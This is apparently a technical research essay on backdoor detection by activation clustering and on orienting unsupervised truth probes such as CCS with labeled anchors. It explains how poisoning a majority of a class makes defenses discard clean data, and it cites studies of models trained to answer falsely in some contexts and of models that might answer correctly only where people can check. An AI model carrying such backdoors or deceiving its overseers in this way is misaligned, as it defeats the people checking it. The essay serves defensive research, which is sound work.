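The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlap. The poisoned digit 2 and the poisoned warning signs scored 0.10 and 0.09, while three clean classes scored 0.11. A threshold of 0.12 would have missed both poisoned classes, and one low enough to catch them would also have flagged the three clean ones. Warning signs scored the same to two decimals with and without poison.

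The size rule did only slightly better. The poisoned cluster of warning signs held 29% of its class, and the smaller clusters of two clean classes each held 30%. Only a threshold between those two figures gets every class right, and nobody would have known to put it there without already knowing which clusters were poisoned.

Exclusionary reclassification separated poisoned clusters from clean ones by a wide margin, with poisoned clusters scoring 0.13 or below and clean ones 3.54 or above. Chen and colleagues recommend it and used it for the accuracy figures above. It probably works better because it uses more outside information, namely the labels of all the other classes, but it requires training another network.

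The rule still assumes that the remaining data is mostly clean. If the defender removes the real speed limit signs and leaves the stickered stop signs, the new network trains without any correctly labeled speed limit signs. It would probably misclassify the removed ones, and the clean cluster would fail the test as well.

### When the poison is the majority

Take a class of 1,000 images labeled "speed limit", and suppose that k-means separates the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly. The outcome then depends entirely on the naming rule. The table compares two versions of the size rule, one that always flags the smaller cluster and one that flags a cluster only if it holds less than 35% of the class:

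| Poisoned | Clean | Flag the smaller cluster | Flag a cluster below 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 900 | removes the 100 poisoned images | removes the 100 poisoned images |
| 450 (45%) | 550 | removes the 450 poisoned images | removes nothing |
| 600 (60%) | 400 | removes the 400 clean images | removes nothing |

In the last row, the first version labels the clean images as poisoned and removes them. Only stickered stop signs remain in the "speed limit" class, so a network retrained on it learns "speed limit" entirely from the attacker's images. The defender's report lists the 400 removed images as poisoned.

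Chen and colleagues also describe a faster repair, which relabels the flagged images with the class they came from and continues training. On MNIST this took 14 passes over the repaired samples, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full data. If the clusters were misnamed, this repair would train the network to classify real speed limit signs as something else.

A threshold t below one half prevents some of these reversals because the rule can then flag neither cluster. If a share β of the class is poisoned and the split is perfect, the rule flags the poisoned cluster when β is below t, neither cluster when β is between t and 1 − t, and the clean cluster when β is above 1 − t. With t at 35%, the reversal starts when poison exceeds 65% of the class.

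Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, state this minority assumption outright: the size rule applies only if the poisoned share of the class is below the chosen threshold. That share can be much larger than the share of the whole dataset. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, gives the conversion. If the class originally made up a fraction q of the dataset, and the attacker moves a fraction p of the dataset into it, the poisoned share of the class is

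p / (q + p).

With ten equal classes, poisoning 5% of the dataset makes 33% of the target class poisoned, poisoning 10% makes it 50%, and poisoning 15% makes it 60%. A defender who considers 15% of the dataset a safe upper limit may therefore be applying the rule where it fails.

Tamang tested the 35% rule on one dataset below its limit and one above it. In a set of chest X-rays, poisoned images made up 28% of the affected class, and the rule flagged 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each of five runs, with no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes, poisoned images made up 50% of the affected class. The rule flagged none of the 50,000 images in any run, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. The threshold probably explains the misses, but Tamang didn't check whether the suppressed clusters had separated the poisoned images from the clean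 ones.

The same study ran a second detector, called *spectral signatures*, which ranks examples instead of grouping them. It finds the direction v along which the activations of a class vary most and scores each example by

[v · (h(x) − m)]²,

where m is the average activation of the class. Squaring removes the sign ambiguity of v, but it brings in the minority assumption. The average lies closer to the larger group, so the smaller group gets the higher scores. If the two groups lie a distance D apart along v, a typical poisoned example scores (1 − β)²D² and a typical clean one β²D². At 10% poison these are 0.81D² and 0.01D². At 50% they are equal, and at 60% the clean examples score higher.

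Tamang's CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern, with an AUROC of 0.934 when poison made up 9% of the class, 0.811 at 33% and 0.545 at 50%. The formula predicts the drop at 50% if v runs from one group to the other, though Tamang regards it as unexplained. Combining the two detectors couldn't help at 50%, because both depend on the poison being rare.

A person can recognize a poisoned cluster by looking at its contents, without assuming anything about its size. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the images in each cluster or, for text, listing the main topic words. In their poisoned movie-review data, the main words of a cluster of 479 reviews labeled negative included "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature.

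### Clusters that follow something else

Chen and colleagues tested whether k-means would split a class into its natural subgroups instead of into clean data and poison. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, and the method still separated the poison with 99.9% accuracy. Their explanation is that training forces a network to distinguish the poison's original class from the class it is now labeled as, but gives the network no reason to distinguish subgroups within a class.

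If this is right, the method should fail on a network that learns several tasks at once, because such a network has reasons to distinguish subgroups. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud et al., 2025) reports such a failure in speech language models, which answer questions about audio recordings. The researchers trained models to transcribe speech and to recognize the speaker's gender, age and emotion, poisoning one task at a time. Splitting the activations into two clusters did not isolate the poisoned examples for any of the four tasks, and the clusters mostly matched the speaker's gender. In the age experiment, one cluster was 98% male and only 35% poisoned.

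Concept ambiguity can make a backdoor defense fail. If the activations cluster by speaker gender, a rule that flags the smaller cluster would discard recordings of whichever gender is rarer, and the defender would wrongly believe that the backdoor was gone.

With four clusters instead of two, Fortier and colleagues found the poison concentrated in one cluster for every task. But they chose that number by trial and error, which requires knowing where the poison is. More clusters also make naming harder. In the emotion experiment, 84% of one cluster consisted of people saying "It's eleven o'clock", so even a compact cluster may only reflect a shared sentence. Size and silhouette rules become less reliable as the number of clusters grows.

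In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 models trained on ordinary data and found in each at least one pattern that acts like a backdoor, though nobody had planted it. In normally trained image classifiers, silhouette scores for sets with and without backdoor inputs overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher. They attribute this to the patterns relying on features the model had learned normally.

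*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this limit is fundamental. Antlers make an image classifier more likely to answer "deer", even if someone adds them to a picture of something else. They are a sensible clue and also work as a trigger, so the data alone cannot show which they are. Every defense therefore needs an assumption about the data or the attack, and activation clustering assumes that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in activation space. Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one whose examples most affect the trained model. This assumption is tied to what makes an attack succeed.

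### How the method stands now

Activation clustering and the minority rule are both still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defense for models that several parties train together, treats the smaller or more isolated of two clusters as suspicious. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applies two-way clustering to models that write code, and cautions that the method's effectiveness often depends on explicit triggers.

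NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the method among ways to clean training data. It notes that such cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. The method therefore works in a middle range. The clusters may not separate if there is too little poison, and if there is too much, the minority assumption fails and the size rule mislabels them.

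Software defaults matter because many users never change them. The *training_filtering* module in TrojanVision, a toolkit for testing backdoor defenses, first checks whether the silhouette score is above 0.1 and then flags clusters that contain less than 35% of the class. On Chen and colleagues' twenty published results, these settings would miss the poisoned warning signs, flag the clean class of merged digits, and leave the poisoned digit 2 exactly on the threshold.

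False alarms on clean data also occur in practice. Tamang's five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 differed only in their random seed. The 35% rule flagged about 3% of the images in two of them (1,731 and 1,499 images) and none in the other three.

### Anomaly scores without a fixed direction

Anomaly detectors extend the idea that rare means suspicious. They learn what normal data looks like and give high scores to inputs that lie far from it or in sparsely populated regions. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a common kind of benchmark, a high score can fail to indicate an anomaly, even though the score seems to be defined that way.

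The benchmark takes a dataset with K classes and holds one out as the "anomaly". A detector learns from the other classes without seeing labels, then scores examples from all K. Repeating this for each class c gives K values of the AUROC, A(c). The *inversion rate* is the share of classes for which the detector ranks anomalies as more normal than normal data:

ρ_inv = (number of classes with A(c) < 0.5) / K.

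The *direction-instability rate* measures whether one direction suits all the classes. Let n₊ be the number of classes with an AUROC clearly above 0.5 and n₋ the number clearly below, leaving out those within a small margin such as 0.05. Then

ρ_dir = 1 − max(n₊, n₋) / K.

If all ten classes of a dataset were clearly inverted, ρ_inv would be 1 but ρ_dir would be 0, because reversing the score would fix every class. With five classes clearly above 0.5, four clearly below and one near chance, ρ_dir is 0.5.

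Ascárate and colleagues averaged both rates over three standard detectors. They used raw pixels and also the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild images from a short list of numbers. The table also gives *class leakage*, the average share of an example's nearest neighbors that belong to a different class:

| Dataset | Input to the detector | Class leakage | Inversion rate | Direction instability |
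|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | codes | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | codes | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette (photographs) | pixels | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Imagenette (photographs) | codes | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

On CIFAR-10, even the better of the two directions was clearly right for only half of the classes, probably because the normal and anomalous data overlap. Nine classes of photographs make up a very varied "normal", and the tenth may lie in the middle of it while unusual examples of the other nine lie at the edges. Leakage measures this overlap and separates Fashion-MNIST from the other two datasets. It doesn't fully explain instability, which tripled on Fashion-MNIST between pixels and codes while leakage stayed about the same.

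Reversing the score does not solve the problem, because it corrects the inverted classes but inverts the others. On CIFAR-10 pixels, this would raise the inversion rate from 0.43 to about 0.57. Choosing the better direction for each class would reduce the rate to zero, but that requires knowing which class is the anomaly, which the detector is supposed to find out. An unstable anomaly score therefore needs a separate bit to set its direction for each kind of anomaly, including kinds nobody has seen yet.

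## Fixing the meaning with a few labeled examples

Researchers usually orient a direction by checking it against a few examples with known answers, called *anchors*. In principle this supplies a single bit, the direction's sign, which Vicidomini fits on his training data. It is hard to know how many anchors are enough and whether they resemble the cases the probe will later be used on.

### Voting on the orientation

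The procedure has three steps:

1. Label m examples.
2. Run the probe on them and count how many of its answers agree with the labels.
3. Keep the orientation if more than half agree, and reverse it if fewer than half do.

Suppose that the correctly oriented probe is right with probability a on each anchor, independently, and that a is above one half. The number of right answers then follows a binomial distribution, and the vote picks the wrong orientation when fewer than half are right:

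P(wrong) = P(Bin(m, a) < m/2) = Σ C(m, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over k < m/2.

With three anchors and a = 0.7, the probe gets all three wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 and exactly two wrong with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189. The vote therefore fails 21.6% of the time. Here are the chances of a wrong orientation for other cases:

| Accuracy a | 1 anchor | 5 anchors | 11 anchors | 21 anchors | 51 anchors |
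|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 41% | 37% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 32% | 25% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 16% | 8% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The table lists only odd numbers of anchors because, if a coin flip breaks ties, adding one anchor to an odd number doesn't change the failure rate. For example, twelve anchors fail exactly as often as eleven.

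Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound,

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−2m(a − ½)²).

The bound is loose (for a = 0.6 and m = 11 it gives 80%, while the true value is 25%), but it shows that the number of anchors needed is proportional to 1/(a − ½)². A probe with half the margin over chance therefore needs four times as many anchors.

A good probe needs only a handful of labeled examples to fix its orientation, but a poor one can need hundreds. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 67% accuracy for CCS on math problems but only 53% on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, even after choosing the better orientation. At 53%, a majority vote of 101 labeled examples would still choose the wrong orientation 27% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 750 examples, which would be better used to train a supervised probe.

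### Why a few labels go so far

Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, studied the same situation in general form. Unlabeled data come from a mixture of two distributions, one for each class, with densities p₁ and p₂. The first makes up a share η of the data, so the overall density is

η p₁(x) + (1 − η) p₂(x).

As in any mixture model, unlabeled data don't determine which label belongs to which component. With two components, someone who guesses the labels will misclassify half of all cases on average, however well they know the two densities.

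Labels settle the question quickly. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, restate the result of Castelli and Cover's work for u unlabeled and l labeled examples. The error above that of the best possible classifier is

O(1/u) + exp(−Dl + o(l)), where D = −log(2√(η(1 − η)) ∫ √(p₁(x) p₂(x)) dx).

The integral measures how much the two densities overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical densities. For two equally common bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centers 2 apart, D is 0.5. Each label then multiplies the second term by about 0.61, so ten labels multiply it by about 0.007. Labels are exponentially more valuable in the sense that the second term shrinks exponentially with the number of labels, while the first shrinks only in proportion to 1/u.

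If one component holds 10% of the data, the factor 2√(η(1 − η)) is 0.6, so labels would identify the components fairly quickly even if the densities overlapped almost completely, because they would show which class is rarer. The size rule in backdoor detection also uses the difference in class size, but there the defender assumes which class is rarer instead of learning it from labels.

The result assumes that there are two classes, that each component corresponds exactly to one of them, and that the densities are known. The 1995 paper also assumes that the shares are known, which a 1996 follow-up relaxes. A direction in a language model meets none of these conditions exactly, because it may correspond only roughly to truth.

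Sinha and Belkin showed that if the true densities differ from the assumed ones by ε, labels reduce the excess error exponentially fast only until it is about ε. After that, the error falls much more slowly, at a rate of 1/√l for l labels, and only if the labels are used to learn a new boundary. For a feature direction, the first few labeled examples establish which end is which, but further examples cannot improve the direction itself.

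### Naming K clusters

With K clusters, the labels have to pick out one of K! assignments. Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, analyze this problem without assuming that the learned clusters match the classes exactly. They compare two ways of using the labels:

- *Majority vote* gives each cluster the most common label among the anchors that fall in it.
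- *Maximum likelihood* picks the one-to-one assignment under which the labeled examples are most probable. An anchor deep inside a cluster counts for more than one near the edge.

The vote works if the right label is more common than any other label in every cluster. Let Δ be the smallest lead of the right label over its nearest rival, as a share of the cluster. For equally likely clusters, a sufficient number of random labels for a failure rate of at most δ is

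n = K log(K/δ) (1 + 18/Δ²).

For ten clusters, Δ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 3,900 labels, which is far too high. In an experiment with ten handwritten digits and 10% of the labels wrong, maximum likelihood recovered the assignment almost perfectly with fewer than 40 labels. Majority vote did worse, especially when clusters overlapped. The formula is still useful for its growth rate, which is K log K for K clusters.

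This growth has a simple explanation. Even if clusters are perfect and one label is enough to name each, random labels have to hit every cluster at least once. This is the *coupon collector's problem*, named after someone who buys random packets until the set is complete. When k of the K classes are still missing, the next label finds a new one with probability k/K, which takes K/k labels on average. Adding up these waits gives

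K (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

The total is 3 labels for two classes, about 29 for ten and about 519 for a hundred. If the classes aren't equally common, the total depends mostly on the rarest one. A class that makes up 0.1% of the data takes 1,000 labels on average to appear once.

The clustering method assigns each example to a cluster before anyone labels it, so a researcher can reduce the labeling needed by choosing a few examples from each cluster. With ten clusters and five examples from each, 50 labels cover every cluster.

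Neither approach scales to sparse autoencoders. With 34 million equally common features, labeling random examples until each feature had appeared once would take about 600 million labels, and picking five examples per feature would take 170 million. SAE features also differ greatly in how often they fire, and many can be active at once. The bigger obstacle is that matching requires a list of K names, and nobody has a list of 34 million concepts a language model might represent.

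*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) reports a more encouraging result, in which the number of labeled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. However, each example is labeled with the values of all the concepts, so 20 examples with ten concepts contain 200 labels. The proof also requires the learned variables to be almost uncorrelated, with correlations below about 0.07, although the method worked in experiments with stronger correlations.

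Their experiments also show that the number of labeled examples needed depends heavily on the unsupervised method. They took the ten variables learned by each of two unsupervised methods on the same kind of data and matched them to ten known variables. With the better method, 20 labeled examples were enough to match nearly every variable correctly. With the other, 41% of the matches were still wrong after 20 examples, 20% after 100 and 2% after 1,000.

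Labels can't repair clusters that don't correspond to the classes. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives an example from systems that learn to recognize digits through an addition task. If a system has only shuffled the digits' names, for example by calling every 4 an "8", a few labels will undo the shuffle, but if it answers "6" for two different digits, no renaming can separate them. Similarly, Dan and colleagues' error bound includes a term for the distance between the learned mixture and the true one, which remains however many labels are available.

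### How researchers orient probes in practice

Some supervised methods, such as *difference in means*, need no separate step to assign meaning. Difference in means subtracts the average activation of false statements from that of true ones, so the result points toward "true". For the principal component, which is found without labels, EleutherAI suggests using labels to pick the orientation with the higher training accuracy.

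Adding labels to the training objective doesn't necessarily fix the sign. EleutherAI's VINC-S includes a supervised term that rewards a direction w for separating the average true activation from the average false one, but this term, like the variance, is the same for w and −w. EleutherAI therefore uses the labels again to choose the sign by AUROC. The extra terms also improved results only slightly. On a test of transfer to untruthful contexts, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 averaged over layers, compared with 0.63 for difference in means and 0.611 for the principal component.

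Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025), in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for these methods, handle the sign with *Platt scaling*. This technique converts a raw score s into a probability,

p = σ(αs + β),

and normally fits α and β to labeled examples by minimizing the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. If high scores go with false statements, α comes out negative and the probe is reversed automatically.

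Platt scaling and AUROC can give a probe opposite signs. The sign of α depends on which class has the higher average score, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, suppose four true statements score 2, 2, 2 and −10, and four false ones all score 1. The true statement ranks higher in 12 of the 16 true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 and the probe keeps its orientation. But the true statements average −1 and the false ones 1, so Platt scaling reverses it. With few anchors, it's worth checking whether a single extreme score determined the sign.

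### Testing the orientation on untruthful models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) negate a probe's weights if it scores below 0.5 AUROC on labeled validation data. They use *source* data for this, the same kind of data they trained the probe on. They keep the resulting sign when they test the probe on other kinds of data, so a reversal there would show up in the AUROC.

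They designed their experiment to make this transfer hard. For each of eight language models, they trained a separate copy on each of twelve sets of yes-no questions, making 96 copies in all. These "quirky" models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name "Bob" does. In the geography set, for example, a model asked whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere learned to answer "Yes" if the city is in the Eastern Hemisphere.

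Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's, to see whether the probes' outputs would match the truth or the model's answer. In the harder version, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For the geography set, this meant training on large cities and testing on small ones.

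They report how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behavior a probe recovers,

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. In the harder version, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling averaged 0.87.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions to Bob's hard ones |
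|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | not applicable |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% | not applicable |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| Principal component | 66% | 54% | 36% |

This is encouraging for anchors because, on average, a sign chosen on easy questions in honest contexts stayed correct on hard questions that the model answered incorrectly. A recovery of 54% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71.

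More surprisingly, the last column shows that both unsupervised methods did much worse when trained on all the questions, which only they can do without labels. Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to choose the sign here too, so the drop came from the methods finding a worse line, not from having too few labeled examples to set the sign.

The results also depended on uniform wording. For one model, Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question followed one template. When at least ten differently worded templates were mixed, it recovered −1%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every question with the same sentence raised CCS to 52%.

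### What the formula leaves out

The vote formula assumes that the labels are correct and that the anchors are independent and come from the same population as the later cases. Real anchors can violate all of these conditions.

*Label noise* is the easiest to deal with. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the probe agrees with a label with probability a′, where

a′ − ½ = (a − ½)(1 − 2ε).

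With 10% wrong labels, the margin shrinks by a fifth and the vote needs about 1.6 times as many anchors. On hard questions, the noise can be much worse. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task on which models outperform people, and human labels for it were 53.8% and 60% accurate. At 60%, a probe with 90% accuracy agrees with the labels only 58% of the time, and the risk of a wrong sign with eleven anchors rises from 0.03% to 29%. More anchors can compensate for random mistakes, but not for a misconception that people and the probe share.

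*Near-duplicates* make a set of anchors look larger than it is. If the probe's successes on any two anchors have a correlation of ρ, m anchors have about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A hundred sentences of the form "Paris is the capital of France" with ρ = 0.3 are worth about 3.3 independent anchors, and so are a thousand.

The third problem is *anchors all of one type*. Suppose that a direction has the intended sign on 80% of topics and the opposite sign on the other 20%, and that within a topic 90% of its rankings fit that topic's sign. Eleven anchors from one random topic will give the wrong overall sign about 20% of the time, because they almost always show that topic's sign, even when it is the opposite of the intended one. Adding another thousand anchors from the same topic leaves the risk at about 20%. Taking each of the eleven anchors from a different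 topic reduces it to about 4%.

Sentence form can matter as much as topic, since some truth directions reverse on negated sentences. Word choice can also mislead. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the wording of statements, not a language model's activations. Wording was little help on most truth datasets, but in some transfers between datasets the classifiers scored well below chance, because words that went with "true" in the first dataset went with "false" in the second. If a feature tracked those words, anchors from the first dataset would orient it the wrong way for the second.

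The last problem, *easy anchors for hard cases*, is the most serious for safety. Mallen and colleagues point out that training a probe on anchors from Alice's questions doesn't determine whether it learns "the correct answer" or "what the model will say", since the two are the same in her contexts. When moved to Bob's questions, probes on middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

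Mallen and colleagues also acknowledge a case their experiment doesn't cover. A model might never track the truth but use some other process that gives the right answers wherever people can check them, in which case every anchor would support the wrong interpretation.

Canavan and colleagues trained a supervised probe on an easy task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, and tested it on a much harder one, distinguishing safe computer commands from malicious ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data. The same kind of probe was among those that followed political leaning on LIAR. Labels from an easy task can therefore transfer to a much harder one, but success on one hard task doesn't guarantee success on another.

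### Choosing anchors and reporting "undetermined"

Twenty labeled examples from twenty topics, with different sentence forms and a mix of affirmative and negated statements, are more useful than a thousand from one template. The set should also include familiar falsehoods and obscure truths, so that a familiarity detector isn't mistaken for a truth probe.

The anchors have to include both true and false examples. If all of them are true, AUROC is undefined and a vote depends entirely on where the cutoff lies. Choosing easy examples can accidentally leave out one class. One of Mallen and colleagues' datasets asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants and treats large cities as easy. The correct answer to every easy question was therefore "Yes", and they had to leave the dataset out of some results.

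A few of the labeled examples should come from the hard cases, even if an expert needs a day to label each one. Only these examples directly test whether the sign holds on the cases that matter. At an accuracy of 0.8, five of them leave a 6% risk of choosing the wrong sign.

The researcher should decide before the vote what result would count as "undetermined". The error table applies only if the probe is better than chance, but even a probe that guesses at random agrees with 62% of eleven anchors on average once the researcher keeps the better orientation. A sensible rule is to accept an orientation only if a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, less than the usual 5% of the time. This requires at least 10 of 11 or 15 of 20 anchors to agree. Five anchors are too few, because a fair coin gives a unanimous result 6% of the time.

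The total can also hide differences between types of anchors. If a probe matches 10 of 10 anchors on geography and 5 of 10 on medicine, the total of 15 out of 20 passes the test, but the sign is known only for geography. If it matches 10 of 10 on geography and 1 of 10 on medicine, no single orientation is right for both, and using the one that most anchors support would reverse the answers on medicine.

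The same applies to clusters. If any cluster has no majority class, Dan and colleagues count the majority vote as a failure rather than forcing a name on that cluster. A researcher with clear majorities in seven of ten clusters should name those seven and leave the other three unnamed.

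## Checking that the direction keeps its meaning on other inputs

A direction can match every anchor and still fail on other inputs. It may track a different property that coincided with truth on the anchors, or it may track truth but change sign between kinds of sentences. Adding more anchors of the same kind will not reveal either problem, so the researcher has to test inputs that differ from the anchors in planned ways.

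### Why the CCS loss can't rule out other properties

The proof by Farquhar and colleagues that the CCS loss fits any yes-no property of the questions is short. Let h(q) be any rule that gives each question a 0 or a 1. It could be whether the right answer is "Yes", but also whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take the probe

p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The probe's two outputs, h(q) and 1 − h(q), sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. The probe's answer to question q is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))], which equals h(q).

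A list of 100 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and by this argument all of them have a perfect loss. Sign ambiguity concerns only two of them, the correct set and the set with every answer flipped.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Reversing a probe leaves its symmetrized loss unchanged, and this holds for each question separately. Replacing each output p by 1 − p on exactly the questions where the probe and some other property disagree therefore produces a probe that follows the property everywhere and has the same total loss as before. The operation is a continuous version of *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two things is true:

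a ⊕ b = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

It leaves a alone when b is 0 and turns it into 1 − a when b is 1.

These theorems describe only what the loss permits. A linear probe on thousands of dimensions can fit almost any set of answers to 100 questions, but it will carry over to new questions only if it tracks something the network encodes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't show which probe training finds, and they ran experiments to find out.

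### Banana and shed

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" uses contrast pairs made from IMDb film reviews. One text in each pair ends by calling the review "positive" and the other by calling it "negative". A random half of the pairs have the word "Banana" added to both texts, and the other half have "Shed" added to both. Since the extra word is the same within a pair, subtracting one activation from the other should remove the word's effect.

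Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how the word can survive the subtraction. Suppose that the network has separate directions for the ending, for the extra word, and for the combination of the two:

| Text ends with | Ending | Word | Ending × word |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative, Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
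| positive, Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative, Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is the exclusive or, up to sign. CCS normalizes by subtracting each group's average, which sets the first column to zero. The last column averages zero in both groups, so it doesn't change. Subtracting "negative" from "positive" within each pair then cancels the word column but leaves +2 in the last column for every Banana pair and −2 for every Shed pair. A probe along that direction sorts the reviews by their extra word and has a low loss.

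Truth has the same form as the banana feature. "The sentiment is positive" is true when its ending matches the review's actual sentiment, so truth is the product of the two. Normalizing the whole dataset at once treats both products alike, so it can't remove the banana feature and keep truth.

On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. PCA, k-means and many of the 50 CCS runs instead sorted the reviews by their extra word, with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information. But when the task was to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means mostly ignored the extra word, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected than the other models.

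### Someone else's opinion

In their next experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced "Banana" with something more common in real datasets, a person's opinion. They introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough on Chinchilla and T5, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. The researchers point out that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her opinion.

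In a third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. It gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, correctly identified the topic of a text unless the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave her wrong answer for companies and the right answer for everything else. Such a probe would have passed a check against anchors from the other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate, though the activations they used also showed a split between companies and other topics.

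The size of these effects is uncertain. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on smaller open models and generally found weaker effects. With Alice's stated opinion in the prompt, CCS averaged 56% accuracy on Mistral-7B and the principal-component method 68%, against 85% for a supervised probe. They couldn't reproduce the company result on any of three models. It is therefore safer to say that an unsupervised probe can track a speaker's opinion than that it usually will.

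### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues also propose a remedy, *cluster normalization*, which has four steps:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
2. Cluster these averages.
3. Normalize the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster.
4. Train CCS or another unsupervised probe on the result.

The table above shows why this helps. Averaging the two texts in a pair cancels the ending and the product, but not the word, so the clusters separate Banana from Shed. Within the Banana cluster, the product is +1 for every "positive" text, and subtracting the average sets it to zero. Truth also cancels in the averages, so it doesn't affect the clusters. But it varies from review to review within a cluster, so the normalization doesn't remove it.

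In the random-words test on Mistral-7B, cluster normalization raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of the principal-component method from 51% to 81%. A supervised probe reached 94%. In the test with Alice's opinion, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but the principal-component method rose only from 68% to 69%.

Cluster normalization did not make the results less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On CommonClaim, a set of claims that includes many common misconceptions, the principal-component method scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% when the prompt first told the model to read claims literally and avoid common myths. The scores were the same without cluster normalization. Supervised probes scored 81% with every prompt, so the information was present even with the plain prompt, where the unsupervised method found less of it. Laurito and colleagues also say that their method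 can't separate what a model knows from what it attributes to a character.

### Unbalanced answers

Normalization can also remove truth itself. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues tested CCS only on questions where "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. Suppose that "Yes" is correct for a share π of the questions, and that the truth direction gives +1 to true texts and −1 to false ones. The "Yes" texts then average 2π − 1 and the "No" texts 1 − 2π. After subtracting these averages, the difference between the two texts is 4(1 − π) if the answer is "Yes" and −4π if it is "No":

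| Share of "Yes" | Difference if "Yes" is right | Difference if "No" is right | Variance, relative to a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0% |

The signs stay correct until the last row, but the value for the more common answer moves so close to zero that a little noise reverses its sign. The variance also shrinks, so a method that looks for the direction of greatest variance becomes more likely to pick a different direction. In experiments, CCS performed considerably worse on IMDb once the split reached 20/80, and on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, at 10/90.

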